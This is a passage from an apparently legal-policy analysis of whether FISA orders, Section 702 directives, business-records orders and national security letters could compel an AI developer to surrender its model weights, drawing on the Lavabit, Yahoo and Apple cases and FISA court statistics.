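Title VIII of FISA defines "assistance" broadly, as providing information, facilities "or another form of assistance", and a lawyer might cite that definition to stretch these clauses. But it applies only within Title VIII, which uses it to protect companies that have helped the government. Protecting companies for every kind of help they have given does not mean the government can demand every kind of help. Congress's examples of information also suggest a focus on communications and customers: contents, communications records, and other information "relating to a customer or communication".

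The weak point of Section 702 is that the FISA court does not normally review each request for help or decide what help is necessary. Senator Wyden has long complained about this gap. emptywheel's *WAG* (2017) quotes his warning that the power to compel assistance might lead to "government mandated de-encryption without FISA Court oversight". A bill in the U.S. Congress would put technical-assistance demands under the court's supervision.

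Until something like that passes, the main check is the company's willingness to object. Objecting has worked at least once, in the 2022 case. Another unnamed company refused a FISA demand in 2014 but eventually had to comply, according to documents reported by Fortune (2017). If a developer chose not to object, a demand that went well beyond what was necessary might never come before a judge.

The court sometimes looks closely at how officials propose to collect information. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* describes a secret technique that the court approved only after hearing from an outside expert. The court considered, among other questions, whether the information would come from, or with the assistance of, a covered provider. People outside the government cannot tell how far the court's answer stretched the statute.

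### The Lavabit keys

The most useful precedent for anyone seeking the weights comes from an ordinary criminal investigation. In *In re: Under Seal*, Judge Agee (2014) described the FBI's effort to obtain one user's data from Lavabit, an email service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked documents in 2013.

On June 28, 2013, a magistrate judge authorized a device to record the addressing information, but not the contents, of emails for one Lavabit account. The order required Lavabit to furnish "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" to install and use the device, which is almost exactly FISA's language. The device turned out to be useless without Lavabit's private encryption keys, because it could not separate the target's traffic from other users' traffic. Lavabit used only five pairs of keys for all its users, so handing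 them over would expose every user.

Ladar Levison, the owner of Lavabit, refused to hand over its encryption keys. He later offered to collect the data the government wanted himself for $2,000 and deliver it after sixty days, or sooner if time allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check Levison's work. It then got a warrant that named the keys. At a hearing, the trial judge did not decide whether the assistance clause covered the keys, because the warrant already covered them. On August 1 the judge ordered Lavabit to produce the keys. Levison sent them as eleven pages of largely illegible 4-point type. After the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, Levison provided usable keys and shut the company down.

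The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014 without settling the legal question, because it held that Lavabit had not properly raised it in the trial court, according to Just Security, a national security law site. Elizabeth Homan, who summarized the case for a University of Michigan litigation database, writes that Lavabit's single-sentence objection to turning over the keys was not enough to preserve the issue for appeal.

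The judge in this case was prepared to order a company to surrender its most sensitive file in order to watch one customer, despite the harm to hundreds of thousands of others. But the case is not a holding that assistance clauses reach a company's own secrets. The order was plausible because the surveillance could not work without the keys, whereas surveillance of a chatbot user does not require the model's weights.

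### Yahoo's scanner and Apple's code

Yahoo's case shows how much work a FISA order can require. In 2015, under an order from the FISA court, the company installed custom software that searched all its users' incoming email for a single piece of digital content. Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016) attributes this account to three former employees and a fourth person. Intelligence officials told Reuters that Yahoo only had to adapt its existing filters for spam and child pornography, but the former employees said the program was attached much deeper, to the core of the servers' operating system.

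Legal experts asked whether the court had treated Yahoo's entire network as the "facility" that a foreign power was using. That term traditionally meant one phone number or email account. The order required a search of an unusually broad set of users' mail, but the government still wanted the messages that matched. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that Yahoo had to hand over its mail system.

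In Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, the Justice Department raised the possibility of taking Apple's source code and signing key instead of requiring its help. That February, a court in a criminal investigation, not the FISA court, had ordered Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple argued that the software would weaken the security of every iPhone. In a footnote, the department's lawyers wrote that they had not sought the code and key because they thought that would be "less palatable to Apple". With both, the government could have written its own software and made any iPhone accept it as Apple's.

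Reuters' *This Could Be the Government’s ‘Nuclear Option’ in Its Fight With Apple* (2016) quoted lawyers who took the footnote as a threat, though a person close to the government said the government did not intend to press the point. The FBI later dropped its original demand, so no court ruled on the source code. The episode shows that government lawyers were willing to claim, at least as a fallback, that they could take a company's most valuable code to search one device.

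The technology site ZDNet reported the same month that the government had used the FISA court to demand companies' source code, and that the companies lost "most of the time". If true, this would be the closest parallel to a demand for model weights, but the report, quoted in Techdirt's *US Government Has Apparently Demanded, And Obtained, Tech Companies' Source Code* (2016), relied on one anonymous person. Cisco denied ever handing source code to governments. IBM denied only that it had provided code for the purpose of accessing client data.

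The security expert Bruce Schneier believed ZDNet's report, noting in *Companies Handing Source Code Over to Governments* that a Justice Department spokesperson had acknowledged past demands for source code and encryption keys. But the spokesperson did not mention the FISA court, and the Lavabit case alone would explain the reference to keys. ZDNet relied on one anonymous source, and two days earlier Reuters had reported that several people who had argued before the FISA court or knew some of its cases were aware of no demand for source code. This is too little evidence to treat the claim as a precedent. Even in ZDNet's account, officials wanted the code to find security flaws they could use for surveillance, so the code was again a means of getting someone's data.

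### What a directive could ask of an AI company

A directive could clearly require an AI company to turn over a foreign target's existing chats and files and to deliver new ones as they arrive. It could probably also require the company to write a tool that copies traffic from the target's account, keep chats it would otherwise delete, and decrypt what it can. All of this helps agents collect one person's communications, and the company can do it on its own machines.

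Searching everyone's chats is harder to justify, though an AI company may well be able to do it. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find the account that entered a particular prompt, it can presumably list every account that did. But the 2024 law also banned "abouts" collection under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service describes this as acquiring messages that mention a target but are not to or from one. An agency therefore could not use a directive to collect a stranger's chats just because they mentioned a target's email address.

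A scan like Yahoo's would need another authority, probably a Title I order, and would face a stronger constitutional objection than it did in 2015. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they make Google turn over location data for phones near a crime scene (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Like the Yahoo scan, that case involved looking through many people's data to find a few. How far the ruling applies to chats or to foreign intelligence is unsettled.

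Officials might also ask the company to run its own model on a target's chats, to translate them or pick out the important ones. This comes closer to what an agency might want, but it would still be hard to defend, because translation and analysis normally happen after the acquisition is complete. If a court allowed it anyway, the company would send the results but keep the weights.

The government could need the weights if a company kept a target's history only as lists of numbers computed by the model. Some AI systems save parts of a conversation this way, and the numbers may mean little without the model. The weights would then work much like Lavabit's keys, and a government lawyer could make nearly the same argument as in that case. This may never come up, because companies normally keep the text as well. If it did, the obvious solution would be for the company to decode the history itself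 and hand over readable text. A developer that promptly offered to do that, and let the government check the results, would be in a much better position than Levison was.

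## FISA wiretap and search orders against foreign powers and their agents

A company has a duty to assist only when officials have a lawful target. Under Titles I and III of FISA, which cover electronic surveillance and physical searches, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An ordinary American developer is neither, so officials cannot use these orders to take its weights.

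FISA wiretap and search orders are much less strict about what investigators may copy than about whom they may target. If an employee steals a model for a foreign intelligence service, or a foreign government secretly runs the developer, a search order could lawfully give the government a complete copy of the weights. Agencies would then face limits on keeping and using that copy. The repeal of Title VII left the wiretap and search titles in force.

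### From the agency to the judge

A federal officer, often at the FBI, swears to the facts in an application. The officer must identify or describe the target and give reasons for believing that it is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that such a power or agent uses the places to be monitored. According to the Congressional Research Service, the officer must also describe the information sought, propose minimization procedures and say how long the surveillance will last. An overview by the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists two more requirements, an account of earlier applications and a description of how agents will carry out the surveillance.

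Congress added to this list in 2024. The officer must now certify that the application is accurate and complete, and include known facts that could help clear the target. If the target is a US person, a Title I application also summarizes the investigative techniques agents have already tried, as ODNI explains.

Next, under the U.S. Code (2021), a senior national security official must sign a certification that the government is seeking foreign intelligence information, that getting it is a significant purpose of the request, and that normal investigative techniques cannot reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General must approve the application before the court can act on it.

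The government normally sends the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, as the Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in its annual report. The court's own lawyers review applications. If they or the judge raise concerns, the government can add facts, narrow the request or drop it. The judge then rules without hearing from the target.

### Two findings, both about the target

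For a physical search, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* requires the judge to find probable cause for two things:

1. The target is a foreign power or an agent of a foreign power.
2. A foreign power or its agent owns, uses or possesses the premises or property, or is about to, or the property is in transit to or from one of them.

Title I requires the same finding about the target. It also requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" (typically a phone number or email account) or place at which the government directs the surveillance.

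A judge who makes these findings and is satisfied with the minimization procedures and the paperwork "shall" issue the order, with or without changes, even if the judge thinks the collection is a bad idea.

Neither finding concerns the type of data. Under the U.S. Code, a search application must include facts supporting the belief that the property "contains foreign intelligence information", but the judge need not find probable cause that it does. The judge reviews the substance of the official's certification only when the target is a US person, and then only for clear error. If the target is not a US person, the judge might therefore approve an application that makes a doubtful claim that a set of weights is foreign intelligence information.

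The definitions of the two methods are also broad enough to cover a stored file. Most of the U.S. Code's definition of electronic surveillance deals with communications in transit between people, but one part covers the use of a surveillance device inside the United States to acquire information "other than from a wire or radio communication", which can include files on a computer. A search order must specify the "type of information, material, or property to be seized, altered, or reproduced", which can include model weights because they are information that government agents can reproduce.

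The argument that weights are not communications matters for other legal authorities, but it does little to protect weights from a FISA search order. The developer's protection is that these orders can target only foreign powers and their agents.

### Who is a foreign power, and who is an agent

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* lists seven kinds of foreign power:

- a foreign government or any part of one
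- a faction of a foreign nation
- an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls
- a group engaged in international terrorism or preparing for it
- a foreign-based political organization
- an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, with no requirement that it admit this
- an entity engaged in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction

Factions, political organizations and weapons proliferators count as foreign powers only if US persons do not make up a substantial part of them. FISA's definition does not list private foreign companies, so a commercial AI laboratory in Paris or Seoul is not a foreign power just because it is foreign.

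The test for an agent of a foreign power depends on whether someone is a US person. A non-US person qualifies by acting in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power. Officials don't have to show that the person has done anything illegal, so an embassy's accountant would meet the test.

For a US person, officials have to show knowing involvement in one of a few listed activities. The one that matters most for AI companies is secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power in a way that involves, or may involve, a federal crime. The others include other secret activities directed by a foreign intelligence service, sabotage, international terrorism, using a false identity for a foreign power, and knowingly helping with most of these.

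In 2024, Congress tightened the category for other activities directed by an intelligence service. Officials who rely on it in a search application must now give facts showing that a crime "has occurred or is about to occur", according to the U.S. Code. A judge also may not treat a US person as an agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. Publishing papers that a foreign military finds useful, or lobbying against export controls, is therefore not enough by itself to make a researcher or company an agent.

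A corporation is a "person" under FISA, so in principle a company can be an agent of a foreign power. But its managers would have to be knowingly running an espionage operation, or something close to it.

### Emergencies and searches without a court

The Attorney General can authorize a search before a judge has ruled if there is no time to get an order and the facts would support one. He or she must tell a judge right away and file an application within seven days. This could matter if an engineer suspected of spying were about to fly abroad with a copy of the weights.

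It would be a poor way to get around the court, though, because the government may not use what it found in any official proceeding if the judge later denies the application. In that case, officials also may not use information about a US person in any other way without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

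Under another exception, the Attorney General can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a judge's approval. The surveillance must target communications channels that only foreign powers use, or collect technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. The Attorney General must also certify that there is no substantial likelihood of picking up US persons' communications. A parallel exception for physical searches applies only if agents are unlikely to come across a US person's property or information.

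Suppose agents searched a foreign government's office under this exception and unexpectedly found an American company's weights on a server. Under the U.S. Code, they could not use or share a US person's information from such a search, or keep it for more than 72 hours, unless a court order or a narrow exception allowed it. If they had known beforehand that the weights were there, the Attorney General could hardly have made the certification.

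### How often the court approves, and a case where it refused

The government uses these powers on hundreds of targets a year. ODNI's figures also include individual orders against Americans abroad under the now-lapsed Sections 703 and 704 of Title VII.

| Year | Orders | Estimated targets | US persons among the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 352 | 759 | 57 |
| 2024 | 342 | 602 | 59 |
| 2025 | 278 | 606 | 49 |

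One order can cover several targets, and a renewal counts as a new order. A few of the 49 US persons might be companies, but ODNI does not give a breakdown.

Applications for FISA surveillance routinely ask for search authority too. In 2024 the court received 308 applications under Titles I and III of FISA, and 254 of them asked for both surveillance and a physical search, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

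In 2025, the FISA court approved at least some collection in all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance that the Department of Justice reported, which fits critics' long-standing complaint that it approves nearly everything. But the courts' own count includes drafts that the government abandoned after learning that a judge would not approve them. On that count, the court granted 157 of 257 applications as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 completely. Modifications include new reporting requirements, changes to the minimization procedures and shorter time limits. The courts count approval of only some targets or properties as a partial denial.

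In a rare refusal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique under Title I. The government released the ruling, *FISC Title I Opinion and Order* (2025), dated January 28, in July 2025. The court appointed an outside expert to advise it because the request raised a new or significant legal issue. According to ODNI (2025), the government failed to show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, "each of the facilities or places" to be surveilled.

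(This was probably an application from the year before. The courts reported one surveillance application still pending at the end of 2024, and the Justice Department's report mentions one that the court finally decided in 2025. If so, it was not one of the three full denials in the 2025 count.)

ODNI redacted the facts about the targets, the technique and the technology, so it is hard to know how far the ruling extends. The ruling does show that the court will enforce the link between a target and each facility, even when the FBI wants to use a new method.

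In an earlier ruling more favorable to the government, Judge Rosemary Collyer approved surveillance in a March 2020 case about several phone numbers, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons*. The court's outside advisers wanted a narrow definition of "facility", but Collyer gave the word its ordinary, broad meaning, partly because Congress had paired it with "places". She also held that a judge should decide probable cause for each phone number separately and need not then reassess the numbers as a group.

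Under the two rulings, the government can argue about what counts as a facility, but it must still tie every facility to a foreign power or an agent of one.

### An ordinary American developer

The government cannot target the company in the running example, because there is no probable cause to believe that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. The statute would require a judge to deny the application, no matter how much the weights might help national defense.

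The government has a better argument if, for example, a foreign intelligence officer in Washington is one of the company's chatbot customers. The officer is an agent of a foreign power, which satisfies the first finding. The government could then point out that Title III covers property that an agent *uses*, even if someone else owns it. The officer uses the company's servers whenever the chatbot answers the officer's questions, and in a sense uses the weights too. Under Title I, the government could cite Collyer's ruling to argue that the whole data center is a "facility".

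The January 2025 denial doesn't fully answer this argument. If the data center is a single facility, one spy's account might be enough to show that a foreign agent uses it.

But that argument is too broad. A spy who rents a safe deposit box also uses the bank, yet nobody would read an order to search the box as permission to empty the vault. The order has to specify what agents may copy, and the court has to approve minimization procedures that limit the acquisition of private information about US persons. The officer's prompts, the model's replies, uploaded files and account details would show what the officer was doing, but the weights would not, since the company uses the same weights to answer its other customers.

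The certification is also a problem. An official would have to state that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information, which is plausible for a spy's private conversations. The statement makes little sense for a commercial product whose owner the government could approach about a license.

So the lawful order in this case would let agents copy the officer's data. They could keep any foreign intelligence information but would have to limit what they kept about Americans who appeared in the chats. If the company had to help, it would have to help only with that search.

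An honest developer's weights could come within an order in one narrow case. Title III covers property "in transit to or from" a foreign power. If the company sold a foreign defense ministry a private copy of its model and shipped it on a drive from Virginia, the ministry would be the target and the drive would be in transit to it. Officials could plausibly say that the contents would show what the ministry would soon be able to do. Under the statute's text, a judge could approve a search of the drive, and agents could copy the weights.

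Section 702 explicitly bans reverse targeting, but the findings a judge must make for a Title III order include no equivalent. The judge would instead have to rely on the certification, the description of what the government wanted and the minimization procedures. If officials mainly wanted a free copy of an American model, their certification that they were seeking foreign intelligence information would be suspect, but the judge might have no way to discover their motive.

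### An employee who steals weights for a foreign service

A FISA order fits well if an engineer at the company has been secretly working for a foreign intelligence service and has copied the weights to a personal drive at home.

If the engineer is an American citizen or permanent resident, officials would need probable cause to believe that the engineer was knowingly gathering intelligence for a foreign power in a way that may involve a crime. Secretly taking trade secrets for a foreign intelligence service should meet that test. If the engineer is a foreign national on a work visa, officials might only need to show that the engineer was acting in the United States as an employee of that service. A search order could last up to 90 days for a citizen or permanent resident and up to a year for a visa holder.

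An engineer who steals the weights to sell them to a private foreign start-up is not necessarily an agent of a foreign power. Without evidence of a link to a foreign government or another body on the list, investigators would need an ordinary criminal warrant.

With the order, agents could secretly enter the engineer's home and copy the whole drive, including the weights. The drive satisfies the property finding because the engineer possesses it, even though the company owns what is on it. A Title I order could also let agents monitor the engineer's internet connection and record the file if the engineer sent it abroad. Because a search order can authorize agents to alter information as well as reproduce it, they might also get permission to corrupt the stolen copy before it left the country.

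The order would not cover everything the engineer could open at work. Agents might argue that the engineer uses the company's storage system, but the case for copying that system would be weak when the stolen copy was on a drive at home. They would seldom need this argument, because the company is the victim of the theft and would normally let investigators look at its systems voluntarily.

Minimization procedures govern what the government could do with the copy. Title III requires these procedures to limit the acquisition and retention of private information about US persons who have not consented, and to prohibit sharing it, as far as the government's need to "obtain, produce, and disseminate foreign intelligence information" allows. The weights are a trade secret of the developer, a US person, so they probably count as information about it, although Congress was mostly thinking of people's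 private lives and conversations.

Agents would have good reasons to keep the file for a while. They would need to confirm what the engineer took, and could compare the copy with the company's original to do so. Details such as which model the foreign service wanted and whether the file was complete would be foreign intelligence information, because they would help the government protect against foreign espionage. The procedures also allow agencies to keep evidence of a crime for law enforcement purposes. To use the file in a criminal case, prosecutors would need the Attorney General's advance approval and would have to notify the engineer, who could ask the court to suppress it.

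None of this would justify giving the weights to an intelligence agency to run as its own model. A government lawyer could argue that running a powerful model helps the agency "produce" foreign intelligence information, one of the needs minimization must respect, but the same reasoning would let an agency adopt any software it found on a spy's laptop. Because the weights concern a US person, they would have to be *necessary* to protect against the espionage or to serve another purpose on the statutory list. An inventory of what the engineer stole meets that standard much more easily than a working copy for analysts does.

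The developer might have trouble enforcing this limit. FISA requires the Attorney General to notify a US person whose home was searched once secrecy no longer serves national security, and to identify any property that agents took, changed or copied. That notice goes to the resident, so the developer might learn of the copy only if investigators asked for its help or the case went to trial.

### A developer that a foreign government controls

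In the last case, the developer itself is the target. It is incorporated in Delaware and sells its model to the public, but a foreign government directs and controls it.

The company is then itself a foreign power, so the stricter test for treating a US person as an agent does not apply. Officials would have to show probable cause that a foreign government both directs and controls the company, but not that the company had spied or broken any law. A minority investment by a foreign state's wealth fund would not normally be enough, and neither would a large contract with a foreign ministry. Evidence that the foreign government's officials chose the company's managers and gave them orders would be much stronger.

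A Title III order could then cover the company's US offices and servers, because a foreign power owns or uses them. Agents could copy the weights. Officials could also convincingly claim in the application that the property contained foreign intelligence information, because the model would show what the foreign government could build, and testing it might reveal hidden behavior that the foreign government had trained into it. The order could last up to a year, even though the company was incorporated in the United States. If the weights were on a rented cloud server, officials could serve the order on the cloud company and require its help.

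Minimization would depend on whether the foreign government openly admitted that it controlled the company. If it did, the company would not be a US person, and minimization would protect its American employees and customers but not the company itself. Agencies could then keep and study the weights, subject to a general rule that federal officials may use information from these searches only for "lawful purposes".

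If a foreign government secretly controlled the company, the company would be both a foreign power and a US person. The court would then review the official's certification only for clear error, and the agencies would have to treat the weights as a US person's private information. They could still keep the weights if they needed them to understand the foreign government's capabilities or to protect against its espionage. They would have to leave the company's name out of reports to other agencies unless readers needed it to understand the intelligence, which they probably would.

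Running the model would be easier to justify here than with the stolen copy, because experts would have to run it to find out what it can do. Using it afterward for unrelated work, such as translating intercepted messages, would be harder to defend if the company was a US person. If the company was openly an arm of a foreign government, the minimization rules would offer little basis for objecting to such use.

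## FISA orders for business records

From 2001 to 2020, Title V of FISA let the FBI ask the FISA court to order a company to produce "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. The FBI did not have to show that anyone was a foreign power or an agent of one. No other wording in FISA has come as close to describing a demand for model weights. But the FBI had to be seeking the thing as evidence, and an American developer's model would seldom qualify.

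Most of the government's power to obtain business records under FISA expired on March 15, 2020. The old wording still applies to investigations that began before then, and the government uses it a few times a year. In newer investigations, Title V of FISA covers only records held by transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, so it doesn't cover those held by an AI developer.

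### From four kinds of business to "any tangible things"

When Congress added Title V to FISA in 1998, it let the FBI seek records from only those four kinds of business. The FBI also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or an agent of one.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, removed both limits. The FBI could now demand any tangible thing from anyone, and only had to specify that it was for a qualifying investigation. According to Liu's (2021) history for Congress, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, librarians objected so strongly that Section 215 became known as the "library provision", although its text did not mention libraries.

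In 2006, Congress restored some limits. The FBI had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the things it requested were relevant to the investigation, and companies gained a procedure to challenge orders. Only three top FBI officials could approve requests for certain sensitive records, such as library, gun sale, tax and medical records. Trade secrets and source code were not on that list, so a manager in an FBI field office could have applied for a model file.

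In 2015, after leaks revealed that the government had used Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk, Congress required each application to include a "specific selection term". The amended version of Section 215 still applies to older investigations.

### Would a model file have qualified?

A developer might have objected that a computer file is not a tangible thing, citing the case of a Goldman Sachs programmer who copied the bank's trading code. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012) summarizes the appeals court's ruling that the code was not a stolen "good" under a federal theft law. The court reasoned that source code in digital form is intangible, according to MTTLR's law review note *Can Computer Code Be Stolen* (2012).

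But that case concerned a different statute, and the government has long used Title V to get digital data. ODNI lists records of electronic communications among the "tangible things" the FBI can request. The FISA court would probably have treated a file of weights the same way.

Relevance was a bigger obstacle. The U.S. Code's *Access to certain business records for foreign intelligence and international terrorism investigations* allows investigations to obtain foreign intelligence information that does not concern a US person, or to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying. Agents who wanted a model to help them read captured documents would want it as equipment. That wouldn't make the model relevant to the investigation, just as needing cars to investigate a spy doesn't make a dealer's stock relevant to the case.

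The weights could be relevant if someone had stolen them. Suppose the FBI suspected that a foreign government's laboratory was running an altered copy of an American model. Comparing the two sets of weights might prove it, so the developer's original would be evidence. The FBI could also have pointed out that the statute presumes things relevant if they pertain to a foreign power. In such a case, the old Title V could plausibly have reached the developer's own copy, even though nobody suspected the developer of anything.

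The selection term would not have been much of a barrier. It had to specifically identify a person, account, address, personal device or something similar, and narrow the demand as far as reasonably practicable. The FBI could not name a communications or cloud company and ask for everything it had, unless the company was under investigation. But Congress wrote this rule to stop bulk collection, and a demand for one named file is far from that. The developer's better argument would have been that the FBI didn't need the whole file. To check for an exact copy, agents need only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. An altered copy would have a different fingerprint, so the FBI would have had a stronger claim to the weights themselves if it was looking for one.

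Under the last limit, a Title V order could require a company to produce only what a federal court could obtain with a grand jury subpoena or another order for records or tangible things. This limit did not exempt company secrets. According to a brief in the appeal that Agee decided, the government demanded Lavabit's encryption keys with both a grand jury subpoena and a warrant, and the trial court refused to quash either.

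Civil courts order companies to produce source code too. Apple, for example, won permission to review some of Samsung's code in an intellectual property case, according to Reuters. Courts in these cases set strict rules to prevent copying, and a developer could have asked the FISA court for similar terms, such as letting experts compare the weights on the company's own machines. Reuters found no publicly known case of the government obtaining code this way.

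Title V was fully in force in March 2016, when ZDNet reported that the government had used FISA to demand source code. If the report was right, Title V was probably the authority, since source code fits its phrase "any tangible things" better than it fits the language of the other titles. Techdirt thought the report was somewhat supported by signs that the NSA had several hard drive makers' source code. But the NSA could have stolen that code, so those signs are weak evidence of what the FISA court ordered.

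A developer that received an order could ask a FISA court judge to set it aside. The judge had 72 hours to decide whether the petition was frivolous, and either side could appeal. The developer had to keep the order secret but could consult a lawyer.

Once the FBI had the weights, minimization procedures would have limited what it could do with them, much as they do after a Title III search.

Title V also required recipients to assist the government only when an order sought continuing telephone records. The FBI could therefore have demanded the weights file, and perhaps the documents explaining how to run it, but not an engineer's help.

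### Two versions since March 2020

In 2020 the House and Senate each passed a bill to renew Section 215 but never agreed on a common text. The House version would have barred the FBI from using Section 215 where a reasonable expectation of privacy would normally require it to get a warrant. A developer could have made a good argument that this protected its weights.

When the provision expired, Title V mostly went back to its October 2001 wording, from just before the PATRIOT Act. A savings clause kept the broader version in effect for any "particular" foreign intelligence investigation that began before March 15, 2020, and any particular offense or potential offense that began or occurred before then.

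| | Broader version | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Investigations begun, or offenses that began or occurred, before March 15, 2020 | All other investigations |
| Who can receive an order | Anyone | Common carriers, hotels and similar lodging, physical storage facilities, vehicle rental firms |
| What the FBI can get | Any tangible things | Records in the recipient's possession |
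| What the FBI must show | Reasonable grounds to believe the things are relevant | Specific facts giving reason to believe the records pertain to a foreign power or its agent |

The savings clause does not require that the item the FBI seeks existed in 2020. The New York Times reported that year that the FBI had open-ended investigations into groups such as Al Qaeda and into the spy agencies of countries such as Russia and China. If a Chinese intelligence service stole a model trained in 2026, the FBI might treat the theft as part of an investigation it had opened years earlier and seek the developer's copy under the broader version.

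The developer could answer that a general investigation of Chinese spying is not "particular". If it were, the government could still use the broader version in nearly every Chinese espionage case, and the expiry would have changed little. The government could reply that a long-running investigation of one named spy agency is particular enough. No published ruling appears to settle the question. In October 2020 the Department of Justice told two senators that the FISA court had granted orders under the exception "in a limited number of circumstances", all in investigations that began before the expiry date.

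This dispute might not matter much in a real theft, because the developer would usually want to help. If it refused, prosecutors could use a grand jury subpoena. The department's letter says the FBI may be able to use such subpoenas in place of the expired power, but not when an investigation of a foreigner involves no crime.

The narrower version would not reach the developer. Developers do not run hotels, rent out cars or act as common carriers, which the U.S. Code defines as businesses that transport people or property by land, rail, water or air. That definition does not include telephone or internet companies. The only category that might reach an AI company's weights is the physical storage facility, because developers often keep their models in other companies' data centers.

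Where the narrower version applies, it protects the recipient less in some ways. Its text has no selection-term rule, no minimization procedures and no procedure for challenging an order. Congress added these after 2001, and they were lost when the old wording returned.

### Is a data center a "physical storage facility"?

The statute defines a physical storage facility as a business that provides "space for the storage of goods or materials", or related services, to the public or a segment of it. A data center that a developer owns and uses only for itself does not meet this definition, because the developer offers no space to anyone else. A company that rents space to others might meet it, depending on what it rents.

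Colocation data centers rent out floor space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. They fit the definition of a "physical storage facility" fairly well, because servers are goods and the businesses that rent the space are a segment of the public. A lawyer for the data center could object that "storage" means putting something away and that a running server is in use.

Cloud companies sell customers space for data on machines the companies own. To treat such a company as a "physical storage facility" under Title V, the government would have to argue that data counts as "goods or materials". The Goldman Sachs case weighs against calling data goods, but it did not interpret "materials", which is a looser word. A stronger objection is that Congress had used the term "remote computing service" for computer storage offered to the public since 1986. In Title V it instead wrote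 "physical storage facility" and listed it with airlines, hotels and car rental firms, which suggests that it had warehouses and storage lockers in mind.

The Justice Department also appears not to have regarded cloud companies as physical storage facilities. In its letter, the department complained that the expiry had "created critical gaps" in what investigators could obtain. One of those gaps would have been much smaller if the department had thought cloud companies qualified.

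Even if a data center counted as a physical storage facility, the U.S. Code would make it give the FBI only "records in its possession". For a storage locker company, that naturally means the rental agreement, payments and entry logs, not the locker's contents. A colocation company is in a similar position, because the servers and the files on them belong to its customers. A cloud company more plausibly possesses its customers' files, since they sit on its own disks, but it is less likely to count as a physical storage facility. It is also doubtful that a set of weights is a "record" of anything.

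The government must also have specific facts that give reason to believe the person to whom the records pertain is a foreign power or an agent of one. An ordinary American developer is neither, so an order could not reach its weights even if a court accepted every other argument.

If a foreign government controlled the developer, the FBI would meet this last requirement. It might be tempted to use Title V because Title V requires less evidence than the probable cause needed for a search order. The FBI could probably get a colocation company's contracts and entry logs this way. For the weights themselves, a Title III search order would be much safer, because Title III plainly covers property and information.

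### Three orders in 2025

ODNI counted six business-records orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. It identified none under the narrower version, so all current Title V orders apparently rely on the surviving exception.

The three orders in 2025 had three targets but produced 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, up from 63,260 in 2024. The count includes identifiers for people who were in contact with a target. At least one order must therefore have produced a large set of communications records. The figures don't rule out an order for a company's code or model, because ODNI counts only identifiers used to communicate, and a file of weights would add none. But with so few orders, the government can't have been regularly using them to demand code or models.

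FISA's pen register power, Title IV, is used even less. The only order in 2025 targeted one non-US person. Pen registers may not collect content, so one installed at an AI company might show which internet addresses connected to a user's account, but it could not copy a stored model. It also would not need the weights to work, unlike the device in the Lavabit case, which needed the encryption keys.

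## National security letters

Unlike a business-records order, a national security letter is an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025.

NSLs are easy to issue but cover only a narrow set of records. Five statutes authorize them, and each lists the records officials may demand. The lists cover records about customers, consumers and government employees, but not a company's own technical files, so an NSL cannot lawfully compel a developer to hand over its weights. However, the FBI has requested records outside these lists before, and companies have provided them.

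### Who signs a letter, and how many go out

NSLs began as a way to get customer records from reluctant banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*, a federal privacy law allowed but did not require banks to give the FBI these records in foreign intelligence cases, and some banks refused because state law prohibited it. In 1986 Congress made disclosure compulsory and gave the FBI a similar power over phone companies. The records then had to pertain to a foreign power or its agent. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act removed that condition and let the heads of FBI field offices sign the letters. Previously, only headquarters officials could sign them.

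Only the FBI Director, a headquarters official of at least Deputy Assistant Director rank, or the head of a field office can sign a letter to a communications company. The signer certifies that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of a US person can't be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. Since 2015, the letter must also use a term that identifies a particular person, entity, phone number or account, so the FBI can't ask for every customer's records.

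In 2013 a review group appointed by the President recommended that judges approve NSLs in advance except in emergencies. The group admitted that the FISA court, as it then stood, could not handle the roughly 60 NSLs the FBI issued each day. Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

ODNI publishes the yearly totals:

| Year | Letters | Requests in those letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 |
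| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 |

A letter that asks one provider about three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests. The Department of Justice breaks down the 2025 requests in its report to Congress, and its figures add up to the same total, 29,203. Of these, 7,519 were about US persons, 14,004 were about other people, and 7,680 sought only subscriber information. The department does not divide this last group by nationality. The FBI made 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 47,000 in 2005.

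### Five statutes and their lists

| Statute | Who can receive a request | What officials can demand |
|---|---|---|
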